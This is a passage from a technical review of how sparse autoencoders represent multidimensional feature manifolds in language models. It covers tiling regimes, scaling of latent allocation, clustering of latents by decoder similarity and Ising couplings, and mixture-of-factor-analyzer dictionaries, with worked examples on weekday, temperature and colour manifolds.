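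The procedure can miss latents that point in opposite directions. Suppose an SAE covers a plane with four latents, two pointing in opposite directions along each axis. Together they reconstruct any point exactly. But once step 2 has chosen one latent of an opposite pair, the other explains nothing further, so the procedure skips it. The score for a circle would then stay near one half. ReLU SAEs sometimes learn this arrangement, as shown below, so a low restricted $R^2$ is not proof of tiling.

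### Forty-eight artificial manifolds

Bhalla and colleagues built their synthetic benchmark from eight types of manifold: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments. Each type had six variants with different proportions, for a total of 48 manifolds. They used a random orthonormal matrix to place each manifold in a 128-dimensional space. They rescaled all 48 to the same typical size because otherwise the large Swiss rolls would have dominated the reconstruction error and the small circles would have looked like noise.

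Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen manifolds, plus a small amount of noise. TopK SAEs with 512 latents were trained on two million of these sums and evaluated on another million. $K$, the number of latents allowed to be active at once, took nine values from 3 to 25.

Besides restricted $R^2$, they tracked support size and receptive field spread. Support size is the number of latents that fire on at least 10% of a manifold's points. Receptive field spread is the typical distance between points on which a latent fires, divided by the typical distance between points on the manifold. It is near 0 for a latent that fires on one small patch and near 1 for one that fires everywhere.

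As $K$ rose, the SAEs went from shattering to capture to dilution. Restricted $R^2$ peaked near $K = 4$. At larger $K$, many redundant latents fired for each point.

The peak at $K = 4$ is odd. The 48 manifolds have an average embedding dimension of 2.6, so reconstructing general points on four of them with small fixed groups takes about ten active latents, and $K = 4$ allows only one per manifold. Capture at the peak must therefore be partial, though the SAEs there come closer to full capture than the others. The couplings give a more plausible range, $K$ of about 8 to 16, where they separate the latents into clean groups, one for each manifold.

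The label "shattering" also fits the results at very small $K$ poorly. Bhalla and colleagues define shattering as latents that each specialise in one region of a manifold, but the latents they describe there are shared by several unrelated manifolds. The benchmark therefore shows that manifolds are best organised in a middle range of $K$ and diluted above it, but it gives less support to clean shattering below it.

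The test is also mild in that it doesn't require superposition. The embedding dimensions of the 48 manifolds add up to 126 in a 128-dimensional space, so the manifolds could all have had orthogonal subspaces. Their subspaces overlap only because they were placed at random. A language model probably has far more features to fit in.

### Llama 3.1 8B

For the language model, Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs on 4,096-dimensional activations from layer 19, using 500 million tokens from The Pile, a large public text collection. They compared five architectures: the standard ReLU SAE, TopK and three variants. BatchTopK applies TopK's limit to a whole batch of activations, so some can use more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a separate firing threshold for each latent. Matryoshka SAEs are trained so that the first part of the dictionary also works on its own.

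The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, with about 64, 128 or 256 active at a time. The standard SAEs had sparsity penalties of 0.03 to 0.1 instead of a fixed number of active latents. The main analysis covered only the 16 of the 25 listed SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance in new activations. Most of those explained between 85% and 89%. The exception, at 96.1%, was a standard SAE with the largest penalty, which is strange because a larger penalty should make reconstruction worse.

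The test features came from template prompts such as "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside". There were 150 prompts for temperature, 420 for weekdays, 199 for years and about 900 for colours. Other sets covered age, geography, formality, sentence length and political bias.

Averaged over manifolds and architectures, the variance explained rose as the group of latents grew, and levelled off only when the number of latents in it was well above the manifolds' embedding dimensions. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that current SAEs are in the dilution regime, in which the total number of latents is often about ten times the embedding dimension.

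This is weaker evidence than the synthetic result, because nobody knows the true contribution of temperature or colour to a Llama activation. The score is based on how activations differ between prompts, and the prompts also differ in other ways. For example, each year in the "years" prompts has its own digits, so latents that respond to digits would count towards the total. An average over manifolds also can't show whether any one of them was close to being captured.

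Individual latents are easier to interpret. Bhalla and colleagues plotted the ten most relevant latents in each SAE against the year. Many responded only to a limited range of years. Their responses rose and fell smoothly and overlapped with those of other latents. The researchers compared these plots to the tuning curves of neurons, such as the cells in the hippocampus that each fire when an animal is in a particular place.

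Most of the SAEs also had latents for the decade and latents for the last digit of the year, which fired every ten years. A latent that fires in 1904, 1914 and 1924 could be a tile of a manifold if it is local on a helix that completes a turn every ten years, and the years do appear to form a helix. But it could equally be a latent for the digit 4, in which case it would not be a tile.

For weekdays, they sampled points from the three-dimensional space that contains most of the variation between days, ran each point through the SAE, and recorded which latent responded most strongly. A different latent was strongest in the region around each day. TopK SAEs divided the space by angle, while standard SAEs used flat boundaries. If the representation is a continuous ring, the SAE is tiling it. If it is seven separate states, as the sensitivity measurements by Gupta and colleagues suggest, one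 latent per day is a reasonable description. Temperature and colour are therefore better test cases than weekdays.

### Where the extra latents go

Bhalla and colleagues varied the number of active latents but did not examine how tiling depends on dictionary size. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, asked what an SAE gains by adding latents. If tiling a common manifold more finely lowers the loss more than adding a first latent for a rare feature, training will favour the tiling, and a larger SAE may find few new features.

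Their model treats training as a problem of allocation. Feature $i$ occurs on a share $p_i$ of activations, and an SAE that devotes $n_i$ latents to it has an average loss of $L_i(n_i)$ when it occurs. With $N$ latents in all, the best SAE solves

$$\min \sum_i p_i L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

The loss splits up this way only if each latent responds to a single feature and the features occupy perpendicular subspaces. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that absorption and overlapping features violate these assumptions.

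If every feature is a single direction that is either on or off, one latent is enough for it and a second adds nothing. An SAE with $N$ latents then finds the $N$ most common features. For a manifold, the loss may instead fall gradually as latents accumulate. Suppose it falls as $n^{-\beta}$ for every feature, and that the frequencies follow a power law, $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, where feature 1 is the most common. At the optimum, one more latent must be equally valuable wherever it goes, which gives

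$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$$

When $\beta < \alpha$, this exponent is steeper than −1, and the most common features keep a fixed share of all latents however large the SAE becomes. The number of features with at least one latent then grows as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, ten times as many latents would cover only five times as many features. When $\alpha < \beta$, the number of features covered grows in proportion to $N$, and manifolds do little harm.

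A single manifold can take up most of an SAE's latents. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which the most common feature was a manifold, all other features were on or off, and $\alpha$ was 0.5. When $\beta$ was far below $\alpha$, an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features, because the other 97 million latents all tiled the manifold.

### Hollow spheres and filled shells

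Whether this happens in practice depends on the loss curves of real manifolds. Michaud and colleagues measured loss curves for artificial manifolds by training small SAEs on one manifold at a time. On a circle, ReLU SAEs kept improving slightly until they had dozens of latents. On hollow spheres of higher dimension, at least 10,000 latents could accumulate without the loss levelling off. For spheres of dimension 6 to 8, the loss fell with a $\beta$ of only about 0.05, which is the kind of gradual decline that is dangerous under the model.

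The result changed when the radius also varied. For points at distances between 0.5 and 2 from the centre, the curve levelled off at about two latents per dimension. The SAE had probably learned a basis, with separate latents for the positive and negative directions of each axis. JumpReLU SAEs did the same. The weekday circle in Mistral 7B also has a varying radius, so Michaud and colleagues regard this as probably the strongest argument against the danger.

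A likely reason is the shape of the region where a latent fires. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary. If all points lie at the same distance from the centre, this boundary can cut off a small cap of the sphere. If the distance varies, a boundary that includes the nearby points in some direction also includes a wide range of directions farther out, so the latent can't fire only for directions close to that one.

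This argument may not apply to TopK SAEs, which keep only the k most active latents for each input. Scaling an activation up or down barely changes which latents are kept, so a TopK latent can cover a narrow wedge at every radius. In Bhalla and colleagues' weekday plots, TopK SAEs did divide the space by angle. Michaud and colleagues did not test TopK SAEs, so the reassuring result covers only some of the SAEs in use.

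### Which regime real SAEs are in

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs scale badly. They tried to estimate $\alpha$ from Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs that Google trained on its Gemma 2 models, by ranking the latents by how often they fire. Between the 100th and the 10,000th latent, frequency fell with a slope of −0.74 in an SAE with about 16,000 latents and −0.57 in one with about 32,000. They take this to suggest an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their model the slope is $-(1+\alpha)$, so the measured slopes would make $\alpha$ roughly −0.3 and −0.4, which, taken at face value, is in the harmless regime.

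The slope can't be taken at face value, though, because tiling itself flattens it by replacing one common latent with many rarer ones. Michaud and colleagues also estimated $\alpha$ from how quickly language models improve with size, which might reflect the frequencies of their features. This gives a value between 0.07 and 0.34, but they call the idea highly speculative.

Another approach is to look for tiling directly. If many latents share a low-dimensional manifold, their decoder directions should lie close together. In Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, nearest-neighbour decoder directions were more similar than random directions would be, but few were extremely similar. Some of the SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a neighbour at a cosine similarity above 0.97. In the one SAE that Michaud and colleagues examined, which had 262,000 latents, all of these neighbours were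 dead, meaning they never fired in more than 250 million tokens. Many of the live latents with such neighbours responded to single digits or letters. Training may have begun to tile a manifold there and then shut off latents that came too close together, but this is a guess.

The result was different for InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google. In an SAE with 7,680 latents, a substantial fraction of the latents had very similar neighbours. However, the SAE's penalty was on the sum of the latents' values, which barely discourages splitting one latent's value between two copies. Such duplicates would produce the same pattern without any manifold.

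High similarity between latents also indicates only very fine tiling. On a circle, neighbours exceed a cosine of 0.97 only if there are at least 26 evenly spaced latents, far more than one for each day of the week. The Gemma results therefore count against large accumulations of latents on simple manifolds, but they are compatible with the moderate spreading that Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama.

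### Unstable dictionaries

Bhalla and colleagues argue that manifolds explain three earlier complaints about SAEs: that latents differ between training runs, that steering a model with one latent is weak or brittle, and that automatically written labels for latents are poor. The evidence is strongest for the differences between training runs.

A manifold can have many equally good tilings or bases, so two training runs may produce different ones. Bhalla and colleagues compared latents across their SAEs by finding the best overall matching between two sets. Decoder directions matched weakly, the latents' values on random text matched slightly better, and their values on the points of a known manifold matched strongly. But these SAEs differed in architecture, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of random starting points.

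Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of initialization in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 that differed only in their initial weights, and counted how often each latent had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in the other runs. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. The rarely matched latents spanned a smaller part of the activation space than the stable ones, and largely the same part in every run. A synthetic test supported the proposed mechanism. When 20 of 100 artificial features shared a plane, SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the latents for those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

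This is good evidence that some instability comes from different choices of directions within a shared subspace, but weaker evidence for curved features. The shared region in GPT-2 had an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, far too large for a single manifold. The unstable latents mostly fired rarely and responded to word fragments or punctuation, unlike latents for years or temperatures. The matching threshold is also the same loose one that Peng, Kleinberg and Garg used, so two runs could each tile a circle with seven latents, rotated relative to each other, and still count as stable.

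The share of unstable latents also depended on the training method. On the same GPT-2 activations, it was below 1% in the standard SAEs and 5 to 12% in the TopK ones, although the standard SAEs reconstructed the activations less well. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that some latents may be unstable for reasons other than the choice of basis within a shared subspace.

### Brittle steering

If a latent covers only a patch of a curved manifold, adding more and more of its direction pushes the activation off the manifold instead of along it. Several studies support the geometric part of this argument, though manifold steering results come from known curves rather than from latents. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that distances along an activation manifold match distances between the model's output distributions. In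 *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), steering in a straight line between the averages of two groups of activations took predictions far from the target, while following a fitted curve kept them much closer. In *Curveball Steering* (2026), curved interventions beat linear ones on models of up to 4 billion parameters, especially where curvature was high.

In these comparisons the straight lines were not SAE latents. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) did steer with latents in *Look Before You Steer*, but they asked how strongly they had to push each latent to raise a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Latents whose decoder directions had close neighbours needed a weaker push. The rank correlation was −0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B but only −0.19 at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. They suggest that pushing one latent also moves its neighbours, which helps if the neighbours promote the same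 behavior.

That does not necessarily contradict the manifold explanation, even though latents that tile a manifold should have close neighbours, because Khan and colleagues did not check whether any of the latents shared a manifold. They also left side effects for later work, so a latent could be both easy to steer and brittle. A direct test would steer temperature with one latent, then with the whole group, and compare the side effects. Until someone reports such a test, the claim about individual latents remains a conjecture.

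### Poor labels

Automated labelling usually has a language model describe one latent at a time, based on the texts that activate it. Goodfire, which employs many of the Llama study's researchers, gives an example in its post *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* On the temperature manifold, one latent is labelled "Cold weather and its effects", and a latent at the other end has a label about extreme heat. Each label is accurate for its own range, but neither shows that the model represents temperature as a continuous quantity.

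The example shows that labels can miss a shared structure, but it does not show that manifolds make labels inaccurate. In clean shattering, labels should be easy to write because each latent has one narrow meaning. Labeling is harder in dilution, where a latent may respond to several regions, but Bhalla and colleagues did not compare label scores for latents on known manifolds with those for other latents.

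Gerasimov and colleagues scored labels, though without reference to manifolds. Stable latents had 4.5 times as many perfect scores as unstable ones, which fits the idea that an arbitrary direction within a shared subspace is hard to describe. But labels could also score highly for SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. Labels can therefore be misleading for reasons unrelated to curved features.

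## Grouping latents after training

When an SAE spreads a manifold over many latents, one way to recover the manifold is to cluster the latents and treat each cluster as a candidate manifold. This requires no change to the SAE, so it works on SAEs that someone else has already trained. Engels and colleagues did this with a published SAE for GPT-2 small.

The method clusters latents rather than activations because, as Bhalla and colleagues note, no single label fits an activation. Older techniques such as sparse subspace clustering assign each data point to one subspace, but under the additive mixture of manifolds, an activation combines points from several manifolds. The difficulty is deciding when two latents belong together.

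### Clustering by decoder direction

Engels and colleagues argue that the sparsity penalty favours covering an irreducible two-dimensional feature with many latents, only a few of which fire on each point. The decoder directions of these latents all lie in one plane, so the angles between neighbours are small. Similar decoder directions should therefore be a sign of a shared feature.

A toy SAE with two latents fit a single circle by using both latents on every point and shifting its offset so that the wedge between the two directions covered the whole circle. An SAE for a language model has one offset for all activations, so it can't do this for each feature separately.

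The procedure has four steps:

1. Cluster the latents by the similarity of their decoder directions.
2. For one cluster at a time, run the SAE on a large sample of activations, set every latent outside the cluster to zero, and decode. Skip activations on which no latent in the cluster fires.
3. Find the principal components of the reconstructed points.
4. Look for circles and other shapes in plots of these components, or score the plots with the separability and mixture indices and rank the clusters.

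Step 2 removes other features. For example, on the token "Monday" in a diary, it keeps the weekday latents' contribution and drops the latents for capitalised words and diary entries.

Engels and colleagues divided about 25,000 GPT-2 latents into 1,000 clusters with spectral clustering, which groups items using the eigenvectors of their similarity matrix and needs the number of clusters in advance. The Mistral 7B SAE had 65,536 latents, too many for them to cluster this way, so they built a graph instead. They linked each latent to the two others with the most similar directions, deleted links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and took the connected components as clusters. Two latents are in the same component if a chain of links joins them, even if their directions differ.

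The weekday circle shows why chains matter. Suppose an SAE has one latent for each day, all in the weekday plane. Neighbouring days then have a cosine of 0.62, and the next nearest pairs −0.22. The algorithm links each day to its two neighbours, keeps those links, and returns the whole ring as one cluster. With a threshold above 0.62, the ring would fall apart into seven single latents. (Real weekday latents probably also share a common component, which would raise these values.)

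When Engels and colleagues varied the threshold on Mistral 7B, they found a middle range in which the weekday cluster existed. Below that range, all latents merged into one cluster, and above it, each latent formed its own cluster. Changing the number of links per latent made little difference.

They also tested the procedure on artificial data, where each point lay on one of two circles in perpendicular planes of a ten-dimensional space. Spectral clustering sorted the latents exactly by plane, and decoding from each cluster recovered the two circles almost perfectly. This was an easy test, because the algorithm was given the correct number of clusters, the two circles never occurred together, and the space had many more dimensions than the circles needed.

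The final ranking may place the circles in the language models too low, because the score averages over several planes and the circles usually show best in the plane of the second and third principal components. When Engels and colleagues coloured the points of the top clusters by token, they saw clear patterns in all of them but no obvious shape to interpret. The points in the clusters for "such" and "B" also grouped somewhat by the token that came next.

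### What decoder similarity misses

The procedure is based on the assumption that the SAE tiles the manifold. If the SAE captures the manifold instead, a few latents serve as coordinates for its subspace, and their directions can be perpendicular, with a cosine of 0. Three latents that cover a plane at 120 degrees to one another have pairwise cosines of −0.5, and two latents that point in opposite directions along one axis have a cosine of −1. A threshold of 0.5 separates the latents in all these cases, so the algorithm would miss the manifolds that the SAE represents most compactly.

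Tiling can also split a manifold's latents across clusters. Latents on distant parts of a manifold can point in very different directions, like the Monday and Thursday latents, whose cosine would be −0.90. They end up in one cluster only if the latents between them link them together, and redundant latents can prevent this. If a diluted SAE had three nearly identical latents for each day, each latent's two closest matches would be its own near-copies, and the Mistral algorithm would return seven clusters of three. The number of links hardly mattered for the real weekday cluster, so the SAE it came from probably did not have this problem.

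Absorption can also make decoder directions similar, even when the latents don't share a manifold. In absorption, a specific latent's decoder direction includes part of a more general latent's direction, as when the "short" latent includes part of "starts with S". Several S-word latents that absorb this direction would then resemble each other because their words share a first letter.

Engels and colleagues expected a large improvement from linking latents by the larger of their cosine and Jaccard similarities. The Jaccard similarity of two latents is the number of activations on which both fire, divided by the number on which at least one does. It would detect captured manifolds, whose latents fire together, but it would not help link distant latents of a shattered manifold, which never fire together and so have a Jaccard similarity of zero.

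### A model of which latents fire together

Bhalla and colleagues treat "never together" as evidence as well. They ignore how strongly each latent fires and record only whether it does, with $s_i = 1$ if latent $i$ is on and $s_i = -1$ if it is off. They then fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets, to these on/off patterns:

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

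The field $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ fires overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ describes the direct dependence between latents $i$ and $j$. Its sign distinguishes capture, where latents fire together and couplings are mostly positive, from shattering, where one latent takes over from another and couplings are mostly negative.

For example, suppose a Monday latent and a Tuesday latent each fire on one token in 1,000. If they were independent, they would fire together about 100 times in 100 million tokens. If they never fire together, the best-fitting coupling is minus infinity, so the fitting method has to penalise large couplings to keep it finite. The table therefore assumes that they fire together once, and compares them with two unrelated latents and with two latents that capture a manifold together. All the latents are equally common, and the values are for each pair in isolation.

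| Pair | Tokens on which both fire | Chance that one fires when the other does | Correlation of on/off states | Pointwise mutual information | Coupling $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday and Tuesday | 1 | 0.00001 | −0.001 | −4.6 | −1.15 |
| Unrelated | 100 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Capturing together | 90,000 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 6.8 | 2.85 |

All the measures detect capture. But the probability of firing together and the correlation are both close to zero for Monday with Tuesday and for the unrelated pair, because rare latents are nearly always off. Pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of how much more often two latents fire together than chance predicts, distinguishes the two pairs. So does the coupling, which is about a quarter of that logarithm for an isolated pair of rare latents that seldom fire together.

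Distinguishing them takes a lot of text. If these latents were independent, they would fire together only once on average in one million tokens, and there would be about a 37% chance that they never did.

The Ising model improves on pointwise mutual information by considering all latents at once. A latent for appointments and a latent for weekdays may often fire together only because both are common in diaries. If the SAE also has a diary latent, the model can account for this pattern through couplings to that latent and set the coupling between the other two to zero. Besag proved in 1974 that, in such a model, a coupling is zero exactly when the two variables are independent given all the others. The theorem requires every combination of states to have nonzero probability, so it does not apply if some latents can never fire together.

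However, unrelated latents can also have negative couplings. A "Monday" latent and a "banana" latent never fire together because a token is only one word, so in isolation the pair would look just like Monday and Tuesday. A general weekday latent would resolve this. When it is on, "banana" is already impossible, so the coupling between Monday and banana can be zero, while the coupling between Monday and Tuesday stays negative. Absorption would prevent this, because the general latent would be off on the tokens where the specific ones fire.

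### From couplings to candidate manifolds

Computing the Ising model's probabilities exactly would require a sum over every possible on/off pattern. Bhalla and colleagues avoid this by predicting each latent's state from the states of all the others:

$$p(s_i = 1 \mid \text{others}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-2(h_i + \sum_j J_{ij} s_j)\big)}$$

This turns the problem into a set of logistic regressions, one for each latent, although a dictionary of 32,768 latents still has about 537 million possible couplings. A penalty removes weak couplings. The Louvain community detection algorithm then divides the latents into groups with strong internal couplings. It uses the absolute values of the couplings, so capture and shattering both count as connections. Finally, Bhalla and colleagues check whether a few principal components account for much more of a group's variation than the rest, as they should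 on a low-dimensional manifold.

On the 48 artificial manifolds, this procedure worked well when the SAE was near capture, and decoding from the groups reproduced the shapes of all eight manifold types. With many active latents, though, the groups split into fragments. Bhalla and colleagues explain that capture and shattering give well-defined groups, but dilution does not, because its couplings have mixed signs. The SAEs they trained on Llama 3.1 8B, the kind of model the method is meant for, are in the dilution regime, where the method is least reliable.

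### A comparison on nine latents

To choose a similarity measure for Llama 3.1 8B, Bhalla and colleagues took three known manifolds (weekdays, colours and temperature) and the top three latents for each. They calculated the similarity of every pair of latents under five measures:

- the cosine of the decoder directions
- the chance that one latent fires given that the other does
- the correlation of the latents' values
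- pointwise mutual information
- the Ising coupling

A good measure should give high values for pairs of latents in the same manifold and low values for pairs in different manifolds. Bhalla and colleagues found that the Ising couplings and the probability of two latents firing together separated the manifolds most cleanly. The decoder cosine and the correlation did not reveal the three groups. Bhalla and colleagues did not describe pointwise mutual information as a success or a failure.

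This is weak evidence for a method that has to sort tens of thousands of latents. The test used nine latents, with nine pairs within manifolds and 27 across them, and the way Bhalla and colleagues chose the latents may have biased the test against decoder cosine. Their usual selection method removes what one direction explains before choosing the next, so it tends to skip latents with similar directions. If they used it here, the three latents from each manifold probably had low cosines with one another.

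The comparison also differs from the clustering that Engels and colleagues used. It requires all three latents of a manifold to be similar to one another, whereas their method can connect latents through a chain in which only neighbours are similar. On an ideal circle, the Monday, Wednesday and Friday latents have pairwise cosines of −0.22 and −0.90, so they would fail the comparison, but a chain through all seven days would still connect them. The result is therefore evidence against using cosine to measure directly whether latents belong to the same manifold, but it doesn't show that the 2024 clustering procedure fails.

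It also doesn't show that the Ising model is necessary, since a simpler measure, the chance that latents fire together, did about as well. That measure can't recognise latents that exclude each other, so its success suggests that the latents chosen for each manifold often fired together. Shattering, where the Ising model should have the clearest advantage, was largely untested on the language model.

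Bhalla and colleagues also used weekdays and colours to compare ways of drawing a manifold once they had its three latents: plotting the latents' values directly, decoding from those latents alone as Engels and colleagues did, and projecting the original activation onto the subspace that the decoder directions span. The projection matched the shape in the original activations best, probably because it doesn't depend on the encoder, which sets many values to zero. On ordinary text, however, a projection also picks up parts of any other feature that overlaps with the subspace, a problem that doesn't show up with prompts that vary only one quantity. Decoding from the cluster leaves those parts out.

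### Similar directions and shared firing are separate facts

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, proved that neither decoder similarity nor shared firing constrains the other, even if the SAE reconstructs every activation exactly. For two latents with values $a$ and $b$, they measured shared firing as

$$\rho = \frac{\overline{ab}}{\sqrt{\overline{a^2}\;\overline{b^2}}}$$

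where a bar marks the average over all activations. This is 0 if the latents never fire together and 1 if their values are always proportional.

Their proof uses two small examples. In the first, every activation is a multiple $z$ of a single direction. One latent has the value $z$ when $z$ is at most 2, and another has the value $z$ when $z$ is larger than 2. Both have the same decoder direction, so their cosine is 1, but they never fire together. In the second, every activation is $z(g_1 + g_2)$, where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are perpendicular. One latent adds $z g_1$ and the other adds $z g_2$, so they always fire together with equal values, although their cosine is 0.

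Training would probably not produce either example in this pure form. A standard encoder can't keep a latent equal to $z$ below 2 and then switch it off as $z$ grows further. In the other example, merging the latents would reduce the sparsity penalty from $2z$ to about $1.4z$. The result still shows that there is no general rule for inferring one similarity from the other, but it doesn't show how often they disagree in trained SAEs.

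Suvorikova and colleagues also consider a causal similarity, which compares how the model's output changes when each latent's contribution is removed. If the later layers act approximately linearly, this equals $\rho$ times the cosine between the two directions after those layers transform them. Latents that never fire together therefore have a causal similarity of zero, so this measure can't group the latents of a shattered manifold either.

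Latents with nearly parallel decoder directions can still push the output in opposite directions. This can happen when they share a large component that later layers ignore and have small components of opposite sign that those layers use. If the small component is a tenth the size of the large one, the decoder cosine is 0.98. Neighbouring temperature latents could behave this way if later layers responded only to whether the temperature is slightly higher or lower.

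Which latents fire together also depends on the text. Suvorikova and colleagues trained five SAEs on TinyStories-1M, a very small language model, varying only the initial weights. To compare two SAEs, they matched each latent's share of the total activation energy (the mean square of its values) to latents of the other SAE, counting a smaller mismatch between latents that fired more similarly. The average mismatch was 2.6% higher on stories about family than on stories about animals. About 36% of this difference came from changes in which latents fired together, and the rest from changes in their energy.

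Experiments with ten SAEs per model showed no clear difference between the topics in three larger models (GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and TinyStories-33M). Topic may therefore have little effect on the average, but a group that appears in one collection of text may still not appear in another.

The matching could also link latents that never fire together. Suppose one SAE has a single latent where another has several with the same direction, each active on a different subset of the inputs. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the matching then divides the single latent's energy among the several latents in proportion to their energies. Those latents could be recognised as a group by their shared counterpart. Suvorikova and colleagues tested the matching on SAEs with different starting weights, but not on known manifolds, where the latents' directions would also differ.

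### Manifolds found without labels

Bhalla and colleagues ran the full Ising procedure on one of their SAEs for layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, a BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 latents and about 64 active at a time. The procedure recovered separate groups for temperature, colours and political bias without labels. These are three of the nine quantities for which they built test sets, and they don't report a recovery rate for the rest.

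The method also found a group the researchers had not been looking for, whose latents track epistemic uncertainty in scientific writing, meaning the size of a measurement error or the imprecision of a result. This is the method's most interesting result, because the reason for avoiding labels is to find unknown structure. The steering experiments cover temperature, age, years, colours and weekdays, but not uncertainty, so it is still a hypothesis that the model uses this shape.

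It is also hard to judge how often the method produces false positives without a count of the groups that looked like manifolds but were not. Engels and colleagues found few multidimensional features in Mistral 7B, which could mean either that their method missed some or that the model has few.

Bhalla and colleagues describe grouping after training as "a workaround, not a solution". Latents that respond to several unrelated things blur the firing patterns, and the quality of the groups is limited by the quality of the underlying tiling. Goodfire similarly writes in its post on the work that it does not consider processing SAE directions after training the most efficient way to find manifolds, and that it is developing architectures designed to find them directly.

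## Dictionaries built from local regions, small autoencoders or quadratic forms

If each dictionary unit can represent a multidimensional feature, researchers don't have to group latents after training. The simplest such unit is a block, a group of decoder directions that switch on and off together. Fel and colleagues build dictionaries of blocks, each covering a flat subspace through the origin. Other researchers use a region of activation space with its own centre, a small autoencoder, or a quadratic function of the activation as the unit. Each type of unit makes some features easy to represent and others awkward.

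### One region for each activation

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, apply a statistical model from 1996, the mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), to language models. An MFA assumes that each activation comes from one of $K$ regions. If region $k$ generated it, then

$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \epsilon$$

The vector $\mu_k$ is the region's centre, and the $R$ columns of $W_k$ are the directions in which the region extends. The $R$ coordinates in $z$ follow a standard normal distribution, and $\epsilon$ is independent noise in each entry of the activation. A region is therefore a cloud of points that is wide in up to $R$ directions and narrow in all others. Unlike a block, it can lie anywhere in activation space. Regions are flat, so an MFA needs several to cover a curved feature. An MFA would suit the seven weekday spokes that Gupta and colleagues found, with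 one region centred on each day's average and one direction running along the spoke.

Training first uses K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to choose the centres. Gradient descent then adjusts all the parameters to make the observed activations as probable as possible under

$$p(x) = \sum_k \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}\!\left(x \mid \mu_k,\ W_k W_k^\top + \Psi\right)$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of activations that come from region $k$ and $\Psi$ holds the noise variances. Shafran and colleagues trained twelve MFAs on two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each saw 100 million activations from The Pile and had 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions with $R = 10$.

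To decompose a new activation, the MFA computes the probability $r_k(x)$ that each region generated it. These probabilities, called responsibilities, add up to one. It also estimates the activation's coordinates $\hat{z}_k$ within each region, and the reconstruction is a weighted average:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_k r_k(x)\left(\mu_k + W_k \hat{z}_k\right)$$

When one region has nearly all the responsibility, the decomposition has just two parts, a centre and an offset from it.

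### The French word for Monday

In the additive mixture of manifolds that Bhalla and colleagues define, several manifolds contribute to the same activation. An MFA instead attributes each activation to one region. The token "lundi", French for Monday, shows what follows from this. Suppose that weekdays lie in a plane, that French words have a component along a line perpendicular to the plane, and that both contributions have length one:

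$$x = m_{\text{weekday}} + m_{\text{French}}$$

The union of the plane and the line contains only points in the plane or on the line, so it does not contain "lundi". Their sum is a three-dimensional space that contains every combination of a weekday and a strength of French.

Now take an MFA with one region in the plane and another along the line, both centred at the origin and with negligible noise. If $r$ is the weekday region's responsibility, the reconstruction of "lundi" is

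$$\hat{x} = r\, m_{\text{weekday}} + (1 - r)\, m_{\text{French}}$$

The reconstruction is best at $r = 1/2$, where it includes half of each contribution and loses a quarter of the activation's squared length. If one region has all the responsibility, it loses half of the squared length. Two weights of one would reconstruct "lundi" exactly, but two responsibilities cannot both be one. As Fel and colleagues explain, responsibilities represent uncertainty about which region generated the activation, not how many features are present.

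An MFA can avoid the error by adding a region for French weekdays or by using one of the weekday region's ten directions for language. Neither option connects "lundi" to other French words, and a region for months would need its own copy of the French direction. The number of regions also grows quickly when features combine. If any four of 20 features can occur together, an additive dictionary needs 20 units, while a mixture with one region per combination needs 4,845.

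Real text uses only some of the possible combinations, so the problem may be milder in practice. The MFA recovered individual manifolds poorly from artificial sums of manifolds, but did much better once Fel and colleagues added up the contributions of several regions. It had learned useful subspaces but combined them in the wrong way. The test data were sums by construction, so this result can't show whether a language model's activations are sums too.

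### What the regions contained

Some regions in Llama 3.1 8B were narrow, such as one around the token "National". The directions in that region separated contexts such as sports leagues and government committees. Other regions were broad, such as one for film genres. Gemma 2 2B had more narrow regions, and their share grew with $K$, while most of Llama's regions stayed broad even with 32,000 regions.

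Many features extended over several regions. For example, separate regions for emotions such as happiness and surprise lay close together. Shafran and colleagues had the language model GPT-5-mini compare each of 670 regions with its three nearest neighbours. It found a shared theme with at least one neighbour for 61% of the regions, and with all three for 20%. An MFA can therefore cover a feature with several regions, much as an SAE covers one with several directions. To see the whole feature, Shafran and colleagues linked regions with nearby centres, another form of grouping after training.

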